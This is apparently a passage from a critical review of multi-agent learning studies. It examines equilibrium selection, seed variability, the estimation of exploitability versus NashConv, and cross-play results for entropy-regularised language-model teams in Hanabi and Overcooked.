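Gonzales and colleagues attribute the Nash method's brittleness to inconsistent equilibrium selection, which a unique smoothed equilibrium would avoid. The experiments fit only part of that argument. QRE-OVI has the smoothing but not the risk aversion, and in Overcooked it did about as well as NQOVI with unfamiliar partners and its performance dropped just as much with perturbed ones. Gonzales and colleagues conclude that risk aversion is the main source of the cross-play advantage. If so, smoothing alone doesn't explain the robustness, and a smoothly varying equilibrium may contribute little to it.

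It is also doubtful that the smoothed equilibria were unique. The paper gives the smoothing parameter for the stag hunt as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another. This is probably a temperature, the inverse of the precision λ, because agents with a λ that low would have acted almost at random. λ would then be 20 or 10. In the one-shot stag hunt with these payoffs, a logit equilibrium without risk aversion is unique only for λ up to 1, or up to 4 if the payoffs are divided by 4, as they were in training. The stage games on the grid are more complicated, and uniqueness in them would need a separate argument.

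Inconsistent equilibrium selection may still be what slowed NQOVI in the kitchen. To test this directly, one could change only the selector, for instance by giving the Nash solver a fixed tie-breaking rule, and check whether the gap in self-play closes.

All these results come from one training seed. Averaging over 200 test episodes reduces the noise in measuring a trained policy, but doesn't show whether a second run would have learned the same policy. The stag hunt result is somewhat stronger than a single run suggests, because the switch from stag to hare follows the level of risk aversion across several settings. The comparison with NQOVI has no similar pattern to support it. If the Nash method settled on stag in half of all runs and hare in the other half, a single run would show only one of these outcomes.

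### Nash-Q with five seeds

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* trains every method five times. Nash-Q completed only one task, the repeated stag hunt, which has 20 stages. To succeed, the players had to hunt stag together twice in a row and then match each other's action in every remaining stage. The study's selected version of Nash-Q, which also learns from relabelled copies of its experience, succeeded in essentially every one of 1,000 test episodes in all five runs.

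This is good evidence of low exploitability. With 1,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate has a lower bound of 0.957. Since the success rate cannot exceed 1, neither player could gain more than 0.043 by deviating, which is within the study's tolerance of 0.05.

A perfect record is weaker evidence that players from different runs could work together. After both players hunt stag in the first two stages, they can choose either action in each of the other 18, as long as they match. That leaves 2¹⁸, or 262,144, equally good plans. Players from one run might hunt stag throughout, while players from another switch to hare halfway. Both pairs would have perfect records, but if a player from one run were paired with a player from the other and neither adapted, they would mismatch in the last ten stages and fail. A solver with a fixed tie-break might lead every run to the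 same plan, and a cross-play test would show whether it does.

### A deviation that the search missed

For the other tasks, the study estimates the incentive to deviate by freezing all players except one and training that player further. It repeats this for each player and adds up the gains. The sum approximates a measure called NashConv, whereas exploitability is the largest single gain. If two players could each gain 0.03, NashConv is 0.06 but exploitability is 0.03.

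*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* warns that small scores don't establish stability, partly because there are few test episodes. With two players and 32 episodes, the margin of error on each gain is about 0.52, ten times the study's tolerance. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 3,500 episodes.

The study's results include an example of a more serious problem. In one task, a guard on a slippery grid tries to catch an intruder within 100 steps. The selected learner, PR2-IPPO, adjusts each player's policy using a model of how the other will respond, and does not compute equilibria. The trained guard's success rate was 0.000, and the search for profitable deviations also returned 0.000, so the policies appear to be in equilibrium.

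The trained joint policy can't be an equilibrium. A separate calculation in the study puts the guard's minimax success probability at about 0.130, so whatever fixed strategy the intruder uses, some guard strategy catches it at least about 13% of the time. The study uses this figure to show that the guard can't reach its 30% target at equilibrium, but it also means that the trained guard could gain about 0.13 by deviating.

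The miss must have occurred because the extra training failed to find a guard policy with a 13% success rate. The search evaluated each new policy on 64 episodes, enough that such a guard would almost certainly have made at least one catch. The extra training lasted only six iterations, and the guard earns a reward only by making a catch, so a guard that never catches anyone gets no reward to learn from.

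### Differences between runs without an equilibrium backup

The same study shows how much independently learning agents can vary between seeds. In one task, two players race to claim a resource first, and a simultaneous claim counts for neither. Both players use independent Q-learning, in which each treats the other as part of the environment.

Player 2 won 5.4% of the races on average, but the reported confidence intervals imply that it won about 27% in one run and almost none in the other four. A user who trained once would probably conclude that player 2 never wins.

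In a second task, four players collect apples while avoiding a beam that the others can fire. Across five runs, the second player met its objective in an average of 61% of episodes. The study certified three of the runs against its threshold, so each of those must have reached at least 75%, and the other two must have averaged at most about 40%.

These learners have no equilibrium selector, so training can be hard to repeat even without an equilibrium backup. The apple task is poor evidence that different runs reached different equilibria. Its approximate NashConv was 0.206, so some players could still improve, and the runs may differ only because training stopped too early. In the race, approximate NashConv was 0.031, which is more consistent with several stable outcomes, but the search that produced this estimate has the weaknesses just described.

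### Teams of language models

Xie and colleagues first test DICE, the entropy-regularised method for language-model teams, on a two-action coordination game. Matching on one action gives a reward of 1, and matching on the other gives 0.7. As they increase the smoothing by lowering λ, the three equilibria become one at a λ of about 3.8, where each player chooses the better action about 97% of the time. The unique equilibrium in the symmetric coordination game was an even mixture, so here the difference in rewards selects the convention.

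They then train two language-model agents on a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The language models stay fixed, and only a small added network learns to choose high-level actions and some text-generation settings. Over five seeds, DICE averaged 18.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Without the entropy terms, the score was 14.3 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a debate between the agents scored 15.8. The smaller spread shows that scores are more repeatable with DICE, but different runs could still learn different ways of giving hints. This test wouldn't reveal that, because each agent plays with the partner it trained with.

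A cross-play test in Overcooked comes closer to answering that question. Scores are averages over five kitchen layouts, and the last column shows the percentage of the score lost with an unfamiliar partner.

| System | Usual partners | Unfamiliar partners | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, single model | 182.7 | 144.0 | 21.2% |
| Debate, three 8-billion-parameter models | 101.3 | 108.5 | −7.1% |
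| Other fine-tuned team, three 32-billion-parameter models | 109.7 | 110.4 | −0.6% |
| DICE-PC, three 8-billion-parameter models | 110.4 | 110.6 | −0.2% |
| DICE-FT, three 32-billion-parameter models | 121.6 | 122.1 | −0.4% |

DICE's score does not drop with unfamiliar partners, but neither do the scores of the debate team and the other fine-tuned team, so the small gap is not specific to equilibrium selection. The size of the gap is also a poor basis for choosing a system, because GPT-4-Turbo has the largest drop in the table and still scores 18% more than DICE-FT with unfamiliar partners.

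The debate team's loss is negative, meaning that it did better with unfamiliar partners than with the partners it trained with. Agents should rarely coordinate better with strangers, so the unfamiliar partners may have been more capable. In the other rows, a similar difference in capability could offset a real loss from mismatched conventions.

The comparison between teams of the same size is more informative. With three 32-billion-parameter models, DICE-FT scores about 11% more than the other fine-tuned team when partners are unfamiliar. On a layout that forces the cooks to hand items to each other, it scores 132.1 to the other team's 112.9, with fewer collisions and more successful handovers. These results support using DICE to train cooperative agents. But DICE-FT differs from the other team in more than its entropy terms, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes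 from making the equilibrium unique.

Xie and colleagues come closer to isolating it by varying only the amount of smoothing. In Hanabi, they also estimate a uniqueness margin, which is positive when their condition for a single equilibrium holds.

| Smoothing, relative to the default | Margin in Hanabi | Score in Hanabi | DICE-PC with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.032 | 16.1 | 106.2 |
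| Default | 0.074 | 18.7 | 110.6 |
| Four times | 0.118 | 15.4 | 103.7 |

The margin rises steadily with smoothing, but both scores peak at an intermediate level of smoothing. At four times the default, the added randomness lowers the scores more than the extra margin raises them, even with unfamiliar partners.
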